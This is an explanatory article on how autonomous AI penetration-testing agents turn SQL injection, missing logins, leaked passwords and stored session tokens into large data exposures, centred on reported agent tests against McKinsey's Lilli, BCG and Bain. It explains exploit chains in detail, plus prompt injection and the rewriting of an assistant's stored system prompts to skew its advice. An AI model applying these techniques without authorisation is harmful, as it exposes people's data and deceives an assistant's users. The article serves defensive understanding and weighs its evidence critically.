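# How autonomous AI agents turn ordinary software flaws into large data exposures in red teaming

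## What injection flaws, AI agents and red teams are

Autonomous security-testing agents are programs that use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little human direction. In 2026, such agents repeatedly reached very large stores of data through kinds of flaws that programmers have long known how to prevent. Much of the best-known evidence comes from companies that sell this testing, so it matters exactly what they showed.

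Criminals also exploit software flaws. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announced the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches. This was the first time that flaws were a more common way in than stolen credentials.

### From a web request to a database

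When someone types "teapot" into a shop's search box, the browser sends the word to an endpoint, an address where a web application accepts requests from other programs. The shop might have one endpoint for searching and another for showing an order. Anyone who knows the address can write a script that sends requests directly to it with any text they like, so the menus and buttons on the web page don't limit what they can send.

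The application behind the endpoint then checks who is making the request, usually through a login (authentication), and whether that person may have what they requested (authorisation). If both checks pass, the application writes a command in SQL, the language that most business databases use, and sends it to the database. The database returns rows of data, which the application turns into a page.

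The shop's application usually logs in to the database under a service account, an identity with its own permissions that an application or agent uses to act on a database or another system. The database checks only whether that account may run the command, not which shopper is using the application. So if a shopper can make the application send a different command, the only limit is the account's permissions, which may well include reading every customer's orders.

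The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, recommends giving each web application its own database account with only the permissions it needs. This principle is known as least privilege. A login page, for example, needs to read usernames and passwords but not to write anything. OWASP acknowledges that granting administrator rights is easier because everything then works straight away.

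### SQL injection in a shop search

SQL injection is a flaw that lets text supplied by a user run as part of a database command. Suppose the shop's programmer builds the search command by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = '" + search_text + "'"
```

For a shopper who wants a teapot, the database receives this:

```
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = 'teapot'
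```

The query looks up products named "teapot" and returns their names and prices. It can work for years without anyone noticing a problem, but only the quotation marks show where the shopper's text begins and ends, and shoppers can type quotation marks too. If someone searches for a book by O'Reilly, the database takes the apostrophe for the closing quotation mark, tries to read "Reilly" as SQL, and returns an error. An attacker could make the rest of the text valid SQL, and the database would run it.

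MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for SQL injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses the same surname, O'Reilly, to warn against relying on filters. A filter on names would probably accept O'Reilly because it is a valid name, while a filter that strips the apostrophe would record the wrong name. MITRE also describes an item search that should show users only their own items. One crafted search makes the query's condition true for every row, so the database returns the whole table. Depending on the account's permissions, an attacker may also be able to change or delete data.

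The fix is a parameterised query, a database command whose user-supplied values travel separately, so that the database cannot read them as commands:

```
Command:  SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = ?
Value:    teapot
```

The question mark holds a place for the value. The programmer fixes the command's meaning before any shopper types anything, and no character in the value can change that meaning. A search for O'Reilly now finds products named O'Reilly. If someone enters a hostile search, the database treats the whole text as a product name and finds no match.

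A defender reading code should therefore look for any command that joins user input to SQL text. A programmer can parameterise every value in an application and still leave an injection flaw, because a placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. If a shop lets customers choose which column to sort by, for example, it has to handle that choice another way, and OWASP advises matching it against a fixed list of permitted names.

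MySQL, a widely used database, has offered the separation since 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). Two US agencies, CISA and the FBI, issued that alert after attackers exploited a SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer product in a campaign that affected thousands of organisations. SQL injection still ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

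### Flaws that need no injection

An attacker doesn't need to insert anything into a command if an endpoint or data store that should check who is making a request responds without doing so. This flaw is called missing authentication. MITRE's *CWE-306* describes a 2021 case in which a researcher found 86 cloud storage areas holding data on US municipalities, all open to anyone. They contained 1.6 million files, including tax documents and pictures of driving licences.

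Broken object access, which security engineers usually call IDOR (for "insecure direct object reference"), lets a user fetch another person's record by changing its identifier. For example, a customer who is logged in and viewing invoice 1041 can request invoice 1042 and get a stranger's. The database command in MITRE's *CWE-639* example is properly parameterised and runs as written, but the programmer forgot to check whether the invoice belonged to the user.

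Credentials left in code are passwords or access keys written into a program's source, where anyone who can read the source can use them. MITRE's *CWE-798* gives the example of a web application that keeps its database password in one of its own files, which an attacker could get from a stray backup or a leak of the code repository. Often the code is already public. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub during 2025, up 34% on the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets, and its count isn't limited to working passwords for valuable databases, but even if only a small fraction were usable, that would be a large number of credentials.

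Attackers can also combine these flaws. For example, an attacker might log in with a password found in public code, then exploit broken object access to read other people's records. An attack chain is a sequence of flaws in which exploiting each one provides the access or information needed to exploit the next.

### The agent's loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and selects each action based on the result of the last one. The tools may include a web browser, a command line or a program that sends requests to endpoints. Ordinary software around the model carries out each action and returns the result to the model as text.

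Suppose someone asks an agent to test the toy shop. The agent reads a list of endpoints in the shop's public documentation, picks the search endpoint, and sends an ordinary word, then a word with an apostrophe. The second request returns a database error that includes part of the command. From this the agent can work out that the application joins text to build the command, and probably how, and it writes its next request accordingly. MITRE warns about this kind of error message because it helps an attacker refine the next attempt.

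A conventional vulnerability scanner runs a fixed list of checks. It might well trigger the same error, and a good one would report it, but it would then move on to the next check and leave a person to work out what an attacker could do with the error. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev and Nath, 2026) describes older tools that went further, combining scanner results with a map of the network to work out likely routes of attack, but these tools depended on databases of known flaws and on rules that experts had written in advance. A language model can read an unfamiliar error message, a page of documentation or a piece of source code and guess what it implies for security.

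The difference between agents and scanners is easy to exaggerate, since agents often run scanners as tools. Scanners also have the advantage of consistency, whereas an agent may try a different approach on each run or give up on one that would have worked.

### Tests, contests and permission

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find and report its weaknesses. Under the definition of *red team* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, the team is authorised and should also demonstrate what works for the defenders. A full exercise tests the defenders as well as the software, including whether they notice the intruder and how long they take. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the defenders therefore resist attack over a significant period, in realistic working conditions.

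Penetration testing is usually narrower than red teaming. Testers try to defeat the security features of an agreed target, within agreed limits. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual phases: gather information, identify services and ways in, exploit a weakness to gain access, then use that access to go further. Most penetration tests look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry. Attack chains were therefore part of the job well before AI agents arrived. Companies often use "red teaming" to mean either kind of test.

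A capture-the-flag exercise is a security test in which the attacker must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a target machine. It began as a contest and a way of training people, and it suits agents well because success is easy to score. It is also easier than attacking a real system because, as Deng and colleagues point out, designers make sure each challenge has a solution. A real system may have no exploitable flaw, or may have one somewhere among a very large number of endpoints.

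Researchers make heavy use of capture-the-flag tasks in capability evaluations, which measure what a model or agent can do under controlled conditions. These evaluations test the agent rather than the target. A high score shows that an agent can carry out certain techniques, but it gives little information about whether a given company is safe. Deng and colleagues interpret their own benchmark results as measures of specific technical skills, not as predictions of success against real organisations.

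A penetration tester normally has permission through a contract. An outsider without one may be able to rely on a vulnerability disclosure policy, in which an organisation publicly states which systems outsiders may test, what they must not do and where to report what they find. Many policies also offer "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. CodeWall, a security firm whose agent got into a chat platform at the consultancy McKinsey, told the technology news site The Stack that it had followed McKinsey's policy and asked for safe harbor when it reported the flaw.

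### Outside and inside

An agent can be in one of two positions when data leaks. In the examples so far, it attacks an application from outside. It starts with no access or with an ordinary customer's login, and gains everything else through flaws in the target.

The other agent works inside the system with authorised access. The shop might run a customer-service assistant that looks up orders under its own service account. An attacker doesn't have to break into the database, only to get the assistant to use its access for them. One way is prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Parameterised queries would help little here, since the assistant's database commands may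 be well formed.

The two positions can overlap. An attacking agent has to read pages and error messages that its target controls. Rahul Dev and Nath warn that a hostile target could use this content to turn the agent's tools against someone else.

### Reachable, accessed and copied data

Suppose the toy shop's database holds 1,000,000 customer records. A tester's agent finds the flaw in the search, and the shop's service account has permission to read the whole customer table. All 1,000,000 records are then reachable, meaning that someone could have used the flaw to read them. The agent queries the table's row count, which returns only a single number. It then displays 20 records to check that they are real. Those 20 are the accessed data, meaning the data someone actually read. The tester keeps 5 of them as proof and deletes the rest. Those 5 are the copied data, meaning the data someone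 took away.

This event could fairly be described as "AI agent exposes a million customers" or as "the tester looked at 20 records". The row count is good evidence of how much data was reachable, but the agent could get it without reading any customer's details. The figure of 1.6 million files in the municipal storage case is also a count of reachable data.

Verizon's breach study draws a similar line. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the 2025 edition counted an event as a breach only after confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, and that potential exposure was not enough. Of the 22,052 incidents in that edition, 12,195 qualified. (The rest were not all near misses of this sort, since an attack that merely knocks a service offline is an incident too.)

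Each quantity also needs its own kind of proof. An investigator can establish what was reachable by confirming the flaw and checking the service account's permissions. Proving what someone accessed requires logs of the commands the database ran, or the tester's own records. Copying is harder still to prove, because any record an outsider displays has already crossed the network to the outsider's machine, and the victim mostly has to trust the outsider about whether it stayed there.

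So a company's statement that it found no evidence of access is about as reliable as its logs. Such a statement can also be consistent with a tester's large number. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* presents its figures as the scale of data "accessible without authentication", while McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) reports no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. Both could be true, because data can be reachable without having been accessed.

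## From public API documentation to McKinsey's chat database

Lilli is a chat assistant that McKinsey built for its consultants, who use it to search the firm's past research and work on material for clients. According to CodeWall, McKinsey launched it in 2023, and the firm's roughly 43,000 employees now send it more than 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall pointed its agent at Lilli, giving it only a domain name, with no login or inside knowledge. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write everything in the production database, the live one that the consultants were using.

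McKinsey has confirmed that Lilli had a vulnerability but hasn't described it, so all the technical detail comes from CodeWall. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, wrote on the forum Hacker News that a language model had written most of the factual content in CodeWall's post from the agent's findings, and that he had written the introduction and summary himself.

### Twenty-two open endpoints

The agent first mapped what the domain exposed to the internet and found that Lilli's API documentation was public. An API (application programming interface) is the set of endpoints, or addresses, that an application provides for other programs, and its documentation lists each endpoint and the data to send there. Lilli's documentation covered more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login.

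Many companies publish their API documentation on purpose, and doing so isn't a flaw in itself. Here, the documentation let the agent go through a list of endpoints and see which ones responded without authentication. Otherwise, the agent would have had to guess the addresses or piece them together from the code behind Lilli's web pages.

An endpoint without a login can be harmless if it only reports whether the service is running. But one of Lilli's 22 endpoints without a login saved users' search queries to the database. Although it returned little, it let anyone on the internet send text that ended up in a database command, which ran with the application's permissions.

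### A field name inside the command

CodeWall reports that Lilli's programmers had parameterised the values in that command, the standard fix for SQL injection, but the flaw was in the names that went with those values.

Programs usually send data to an API as JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a name. If the toy shop recorded its customers' searches, a browser might send it this:

```
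{"search_text": "teapot", "department": "kitchen"}
```

The words to the left of each colon are field names, which programmers also call keys. The shop's programmer could write a command with fixed column names. But suppose the programmer expects to add more fields later, and so writes code that takes the field names from the request and uses them as column names:

```
Command:  INSERT INTO searches (search_text, department) VALUES (?, ?)
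Values:   teapot, kitchen
```

The code correctly sends the two values separately from the command, but the two column names also come from the customer's request. The shop's web page always sends the same two names, so the code works, and a reviewer who sees the question marks might well conclude it's safe. But someone who writes a request by hand can replace "department" with other text, which becomes part of the command.

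Adding more question-mark placeholders wouldn't help, because a placeholder can't stand for a column name. A database plans how to run a command before it receives the values, and the plan depends on which table and columns the command uses. Which database Lilli uses isn't public, but this limit is general. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has functions that put safe quotation marks around a name, but programmers have to remember to use them. OWASP considers it a sign of poor design to let users' input choose table or column names, and suggests a full rewrite where time allows.

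Good programmers make this mistake. Django, a popular framework for building websites in Python, had a flaw of the same kind in 2025. If an application passed along a specially made dictionary, which is a set of names paired with values much like a JSON object, an attacker could inject SQL through column aliases, the names that a query gives to columns in its results. Django's next security releases fixed another such flaw, and the team rated both as high severity. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo cites a further case in Payload, a system for managing website content, as a reason to find CodeWall's story plausible. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications.

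### Fifteen attempts and their error messages

CodeWall also ran ZAP, a free and widely used vulnerability scanner, against Lilli and says the scanner missed the flaw. Such scanners typically send a documented request many times, each time replacing one value with a test string. They usually leave the field names unchanged because most applications ignore fields they don't recognise. Edward Kiledjian's *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the most detailed critique of CodeWall's claims, accepts this part of the account. Kiledjian writes that most testing tools and methods concentrate on values, so many assessments could miss a flaw in the names.

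Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. That may be a little unfair. In the Hacker News discussion of CodeWall's post, an anonymous commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that Lilli had been reachable only from McKinsey's internal network at least until about a year earlier. If so, an outside scanner couldn't have reached the endpoint for much of that time. The same commenter said that McKinsey required an outside penetration test before every launch, even small ones, which would mean that some human testers had a chance to find the flaw.

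The agent got further because of an error message. One of its requests made the database fail, and the error that came back repeated the field name exactly as the agent had sent it. In the toy shop, a request that renamed "department" to "colour" might bring back an error along these lines:

```
column "colour" of table "searches" does not exist
```

The database could only have reported the name as a missing column if it had received the name as part of the command. The error also reveals the table's name. Another request can then trigger a slightly different error that shows a little more of the command around the name.

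CodeWall counts fifteen such attempts before live data started coming back. When the first real employee identifier appeared, the agent's written reasoning included the word "WOW!". CodeWall calls the attempts "blind", meaning that the application never displays the query's results and the attacker has to infer them. The term fits an endpoint that saves searches and doesn't need to return results. But blind injection is usually slow, and Kiledjian doubts that CodeWall has given enough detail to support a claim of full read and write access in fifteen attempts and two hours, though he allows that wordy error messages could have sped up the process.

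A skilled human tester who saw a field name in a database error would also have suspected injection, but the agent could examine a great many endpoints this closely at low cost. The Stack, citing Price, reports that the run cost about $20 in tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. That figure excludes the cost of building the agent, Price's time and any targets where the agent found nothing. CodeWall says that no human was involved during the attack, but it hasn't published a log of the run, so outsiders can't check this.

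### From the database to employees' search histories

CodeWall says the agent also combined the injection with broken object-level access control to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall gives no details, but the two flaws are a natural combination.

To exploit broken object access, an attacker needs other people's identifiers. Invoice numbers that go up by one are easy to guess, but many applications give each user a long random identifier that nobody could guess in practice. Suppose the toy shop does this, and one of its endpoints returns the order history for any customer identifier it receives, without checking who sent the request. The missing check could go unnoticed for years. But an attacker who uses an injection flaw to read the identifiers from the customer table can request every customer's history.

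CodeWall doesn't explain why the agent used a second flaw to read search histories if the injection had already given it the entire production database. Lilli may have stored the histories elsewhere, or the endpoint may have returned them in a more convenient form. The injection may also have given the agent less than full access.

CodeWall clearly claims that the agent read employees' search histories, not just that it could reach them. It makes few other clear claims that the agent read something, and it doesn't say how many employees' histories the agent opened.

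### What the large numbers count

CodeWall gave these figures for what the agent found in the database and across the rest of Lilli's systems:

| Item | CodeWall's figure | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | Conversations between staff and Lilli, in readable text |
| Files | 728,000 | Including 192,000 PDFs and 93,000 spreadsheets |
| User accounts | 57,000 | "Every employee on the platform" |
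| AI assistants | 384,000 | Assistants set up within Lilli |
| Workspaces | 94,000 | Areas in which staff organise their work |
| Model configurations | 95 | Settings for 12 types of model, with their system prompts |
| Document passages | 3.68 million | Extracts that Lilli searches when it prepares an answer |

The figures look about right for a system of Lilli's size. At 500,000 prompts a month, two and a half years of use would produce 15 million prompts and as many replies, or 30 million messages. CodeWall's figure of 46.5 million is higher, but not wildly so. There are also more accounts (57,000) than McKinsey employees (about 43,000), and a Hacker News commenter suggested that the extra accounts belonged to former employees. That would fit a count of the rows in a user table, which the post loosely described as every employee.

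Kiledjian points out that CodeWall never makes clear whether the agent read all this data or only counted it, and that it published no screenshots, samples or other proof. To copy 46.5 million messages in two hours, the agent would have had to retrieve about 6,500 every second, through a flaw in an endpoint that wasn't designed to return any data.

Counting the messages is far easier than copying them. In the slowest form of blind injection, each request gets the attacker one yes-or-no answer. It takes about 26 answers to determine a number the size of 46.5 million. Copying a single 200-character message would take around 1,400, and copying the whole collection at that length would take about 65 billion. Error messages may have given the agent much more than one answer per request, but copying everything would still have taken far more requests than counting. So the headline figures are almost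 certainly row counts. This also partly answers Kiledjian's objection about time, since an agent could believably find the flaw, confirm it and count the exposed records in two hours.

CodeWall's own descriptions of the testing are inconsistent. The post calls it "verification-only" and limited to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and establish its scope, but CodeWall advertises the same post on its website's index page with the line "What it extracted was worse than we expected."

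### Instructions that an intruder could rewrite

McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database as the chats. A system prompt is the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user speaks to it. Lilli's prompts covered how to answer questions, how to cite sources and what to refuse.

An attacker who can read these instructions learns how the assistant works and which refusals to try to get around, but one who can also change them controls what the assistant tells everyone else. For example, if the toy shop's assistant has the instruction "Recommend the product that best fits the customer's needs," an intruder with write access could add a line telling it to favour one supplier's kettles or to ask each customer for a card number. Every conversation from then on would start from the new text. The model would be working normally, following what looked like its operator's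 instructions, without anyone having tricked it in conversation.

For a consultancy this could be worse than a leak. CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have skewed Lilli's financial models and recommendations, or made it insert confidential information into answers that consultants would then paste into client documents. Staff would have had little reason to suspect the advice, because it came from their firm's own tool. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, called this "trust poisoning" in comments that The Stack quoted. D'Angelo points out that changing an assistant's behaviour would normally mean releasing new code, with reviews and approvals, but if the instructions are rows in a table, a database command is enough.

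CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's prompts, but doesn't report that the agent did so. Rewriting them would have taken more than the injection flaw. Lilli's service account needed permission to add rows to one table to save searches, but changing a prompt would have required permission to change rows in another. The flaw would also have had to let the attacker run an update command, and many database interfaces block two commands sent as one. CodeWall says a single update command in a single request would have been enough. That may be right, since applications often have far broader permissions than they need, but Kiledjian notes that CodeWall has published nothing to show the limits of the account's permissions.

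CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, and he's right. Security software that watches a server for altered files or strange processes would miss a changed row in a database, but a database can log the commands it runs, and a company can compare its current prompts with saved versions. Whether McKinsey did either isn't public.

Lilli wasn't a freak case. After reading the news about it, three testers at the security consultancy SRLabs looked at another large organisation's public AI assistant. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, describe how a malformed request to that assistant brought back a long error page meant for programmers. The page contained the administrator's username and password. With these the testers could read every conversation and modify the assistant's configuration. They used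 no AI agent and no SQL injection, and they ended up with the same kind of control over what the assistant would tell its users. (SRLabs sells security testing too, and it didn't name the organisation.)

### McKinsey's reply

According to CodeWall's timeline, it emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March, the day after the test, with a summary of the impact. On 2 March McKinsey's head of information security replied and asked for detailed evidence. The same day McKinsey fixed all the endpoints that had not required a login, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the API documentation. CodeWall published its post on 9 March.

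In a statement on 11 March, McKinsey said that it had promptly confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it "within hours". Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence of access to client data or client confidential information.

This denial covers only clients' information and doesn't mention employees' accounts, their search histories or the system prompts. It could be true even if the agent read all the identifiers and histories that CodeWall describes, provided that none of the searches revealed anything confidential about a client. The chat messages are harder to reconcile with the denial, because consultants use Lilli to discuss client work. CodeWall says the messages were in plain text, which suggests that the agent looked at one or two of them, although it might have inferred this from the table's structure.

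The investigators also had little time. CodeWall published its post nine days after the discovery, which Kiledjian considers a short time to complete a forensic review and rule out earlier intruders. According to D'Angelo, McKinsey had already given the investigation's result to the technology news site The Register on 9 March, a week after the fix. The finding also depends on McKinsey's logs. If they were detailed enough to show what the database had returned, they would very probably have recorded changes to the prompts too, and CodeWall's claim about the missing trail would be wrong.

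The two sides come closest to contradicting each other over the files. CodeWall lists 728,000 of them, and says that the file names were themselves sensitive and came with a direct download address "for anyone who knew where to look". A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, that the files were in separate storage and were "never at risk". Applications often keep a file's name and location in the database and the file itself in another system with its own access checks, so knowing the location may not be enough to open the file. It isn't known whether such checks protected McKinsey's files. The source was anonymous and had an interest in the answer, but CodeWall hasn't shown that it opened any of the files, and it told the Financial Times that the agent stopped trying to access them once it had discovered the flaws.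 It is safest to conclude only that 728,000 file names were reachable.

Other people's summaries soon dropped these distinctions. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent gained access to "728,000 confidential files" and to 95 "writable system prompts", although CodeWall had counted 95 model configurations. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* includes all 46.5 million messages in the data that "started flowing back", though it also reports Kiledjian's doubts. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) gets the file names right but errs in McKinsey's favour by turning "no evidence" of access into a statement that no client data was compromised.

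CodeWall had much to gain from a dramatic story. Price told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee, and the post ends with an invitation to prospective customers. In October 2026, SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* reported the company's formal launch and cited the Lilli test as a demonstration of what its agents could do.

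Even so, the core of the story is credible. McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability and fixed it quickly. Kiledjian and D'Angelo, who fault CodeWall's evidence or find it incomplete, still consider the chain technically believable. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If that's true, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, and it doesn't dispute any of them in its public statement. So it is reasonable to believe that a stranger could have reached tens of millions of Lilli's messages through an old type of flaw in an unusual place, and that the agent read a small amount of employees' data. CodeWall has not shown that anyone could open the files or rewrite the prompts, and there is no sign that the agent took the messages away. The agent's record of its requests would settle most of this, as would the database's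 logs if McKinsey kept them, but neither company has published any such records.

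## Why one flaw exposes so much data

Lilli's open endpoint only saved search queries, yet CodeWall says it gave access to the whole production database. An attacker who exploits an injection flaw is limited by the service account's permissions, even if the endpoint needs far less access. If the attacker finds passwords or other credentials in that data, they may be able to get into further systems. The size of an exposure therefore depends mainly on what the account can read and what people have stored there, and much less on how sophisticated the attack is.

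### Ten tables and a log

Suppose the toy shop has grown, and its database now holds ten tables of a million rows each. One lists products, and the others hold customers, addresses, orders, payments, returns, reviews, suppliers' prices, staff records and a log of what staff do on the shop's internal pages. The search endpoint needs only the product table, but it has an injection flaw.

The shop runs its whole website under one service account, which can read all ten tables, so an attacker who exploits the flaw can reach 10 million rows. The search needs only the million rows in the product table. If the account could read only that table, the attacker could reach only rows that any shopper could have found by searching.

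The log can also expose a second database. When someone logs in to a website, the site usually gives their browser a session token, a long string that the browser sends with each later request in place of the password. Anyone with a copy can act as that person until the token expires. The shop's staff also use a separate delivery system, and a programmer who wanted to trace errors made the log record their requests to it in full, including the tokens. The delivery system has no injection flaw, but if the log contains a manager's unexpired token, the attacker can use it to read all 5 million rows of that system's database, because the manager has access to all of them.

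| Situation | Rows added | Total reachable |
|---|---|---|
| The account can read only the product table | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The account can read all ten tables | 9,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| The log also holds a manager's live token for the delivery system | 5,000,000 | 15,000,000 |

The search code has the same mistake in all three situations. A shop with fifty such mistakes but a tightly limited account would expose less data than this shop.

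Making the account read-only would stop the attacker from altering prices or deleting orders, but not from reading all 10 million rows.

A tester can easily confirm the first two totals from the account's permissions and the row counts. To confirm the third, the tester would have to access the delivery system as the manager, probably without permission to test that system. Claims about what stolen credentials would give access to therefore tend to have weaker evidence behind them. In this case, the token may have expired, or the delivery system may refuse connections from outside the company.

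Security engineers call the total reach of a compromise its blast radius. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) gives a formula for it, which in simplified notation is:

```
impact(x) = sum of w(v) over every service v reachable from x
```

Here x is the attacker's entry point, and w(v) is a weight that measures how much service v matters. If the weights are row counts and x is the toy shop's search, the impact is 10 million rows for the shop's database plus 5 million for the delivery system.

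The paper then multiplies each impact by the probability that someone compromises that point, and adds the results. Suppose the account behind the public search has a 10% chance of compromise in a year, while an internal backup job with the same access has a 0.1% chance. The search adds 1.5 million rows to the expected total, and the backup job adds 15,000. Broad permissions do the most damage on the accounts that strangers can most easily reach, such as those behind public websites.

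### Why the accounts can read so much

OWASP's explanation, that administrator rights are less trouble, probably accounts for many cases. Broad access is easier to justify on analytics platforms. The shop's search always runs the same kind of query, while an analyst may want to run any query on any table, so the people who set up an analytics tool tend to give it access to every table.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many deployments, AI agents that answer analysts' questions connect to the database through one shared account, which can read far more than most users are allowed to. Because every query comes from that account, the database can't identify the user or apply that user's limits. In one example, a user asks for a guide to the tax tables with sample rows from each, and gets taxpayers' personal records that the user had no right to see.

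Splitting data into separate stores doesn't help if one account can open them all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses how a company lost both its production database and the backup. The operator thought of the two as separate, but the same identity had permission to delete both.

### BCG's open query endpoint

On 12 March 2026, three days after publishing its post on McKinsey, CodeWall directed its agent at a rival consultancy, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), giving it only the company's name. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes an even simpler way in than at McKinsey. The agent found thousands of BCG's web addresses and services, most of which led to login pages. One portal, for data and AI tools, had public documentation listing 372 endpoints. Most of these also required a login, but one ran SQL commands from anyone and returned the results.

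The flaw in BCG's endpoint was missing authentication. CodeWall describes the endpoint as an internal tool for analysts. It existed to run whatever SQL it received, so this wasn't strictly SQL injection, and parameterised queries wouldn't have fixed it. A defender could have found the flaw by sending a request to every documented endpoint without logging in.

Behind the endpoint was a data warehouse, a database built for analysis, with 3.17 trillion rows and 131.2 terabytes of data. Much of it came from outside vendors under commercial licences:

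- 553 million job histories, with job descriptions and pay
- 8.7 billion records of people joining or leaving employers
- 12.8 billion records of employees' skills
- 7.8 billion pay benchmarks
- 201 billion rows of workforce data for assessing companies that a client might buy
- 3 billion purchase receipts
- 1.87 billion rows on what individual companies spend on cloud computing

The agent also found data about BCG's own staff, including names, login times and a list that matched 399 employees to the client cases they were working on.

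According to CodeWall, the service account could write to the warehouse as well as read it, so an attacker could have altered the figures behind BCG's advice. CodeWall doesn't report changing any. The warehouse also still had a connection to an Amazon storage area that no longer existed. CodeWall says an attacker could have created a new one under the old name and received any data BCG later exported there, but it doesn't say whether BCG was still sending exports to it.

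BCG gave feedback on drafts of the post but declined to provide a comment for it. It did respond to the Financial Times, whose report Rankiteo's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* (2026) summarises. There, BCG says that it fixed the problem within hours and that the flaw affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data. (Rankiteo's summary seems to be machine-made and puts the disclosure in 2023, so its exact wording may not be BCG's.)

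If the warehouse was in fact "isolated", the exposure stopped there, as the toy shop's would have if its log had held no tokens. CodeWall doesn't contradict this, since it mentions no credentials for other systems. "Anonymised, public data" seems incomplete as a description. Vendors may well have compiled the job histories from public profiles, but a list of BCG's employees and their client cases is neither anonymous nor public. BCG may have been describing only the bulk of the data.

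### Bain's public password and stored tokens

The agent started on Bain & Company, the third of the large strategy consultancies, the same day it started on BCG. It got in through Pyxis, a platform that part of Bain's private equity practice uses to assess companies before investments. According to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*, Pyxis has a chatbot that helps users analyse billions of consumer transactions from an outside supplier.

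Modern web pages include JavaScript, code that the visitor's browser downloads and runs, so any visitor can read it. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the JavaScript for Pyxis contained a working username and password. CodeWall guesses that a developer had put them in a settings file that was then included in the public code. The agent found them and logged in within 18 minutes.

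That login gave the agent only a dashboard, some reports and the chatbot. The agent then found an endpoint that accepted raw SQL and returned the results inside error messages. The service account behind this endpoint had hundreds of permissions and roles, and could read and write across 11 databases. As in the toy shop, a limited entry point led to an account with far wider access.

The databases held 159 billion rows of consumer transactions, with codes in place of people's names. They also held 9,989 conversations with the chatbot, including some from staff at Bain's clients. CodeWall quotes three questions from these conversations with the company names blacked out, so someone evidently read at least those three.

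Pyxis also had a log like the toy shop's. It contained 36,869 complete session tokens, each stored next to an employee's email address and valid for 365 days. CodeWall says an attacker could have used them to impersonate any Bain employee on the platform. It doesn't say whether the agent tried one, or how many were still valid. The token count doesn't show how many people were at risk, since one person could easily have left dozens in the log. But even a few valid tokens would have been serious. They were JWTs, which an application usually accepts if the signature is valid and the expiry date hasn't passed, so changing the password in the JavaScript wouldn't by itself have cancelled them.

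The finding CodeWall considers most critical is that anyone logged in to Pyxis could use one of its endpoints to create accounts and change Bain's directory in Okta, a service that companies use to manage their employees' logins. An intruder could have created an account and used it to keep reading new data after Bain had fixed the original flaw. CodeWall doesn't say that its agent created an account.

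The data would have been easier to copy in the Bain test than in the McKinsey one. Copying all the messages in McKinsey's Lilli through blind injection would have taken an impractical number of requests. CodeWall says Bain's Pyxis had export endpoints that would run any query and send the results to any outside destination the caller chose, so a single request could have started a bulk copy. CodeWall reports no such copy.

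Bain said it investigated immediately, brought in outside specialists and fixed the problem quickly, according to AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*. It disagreed with CodeWall about what the platform was and how big the problem was. In Rankiteo's summary, Bain adds that Pyxis runs separately from its core client systems and holds no proprietary data. The claim about proprietary data could be true of the purchased transactions, but it seems not to fit the clients' questions about their competitors, which were also stored there.

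### The three tests compared

Everything in this table comes from CodeWall except the last row.

| | McKinsey | BCG | Bain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry flaw | SQL injection through field names, with no login | Endpoint that ran any SQL, with no login | Password in public JavaScript, then SQL injection |
| Permissions | Read and write, whole production database | Read and write, data warehouse | Read and write, 11 databases |
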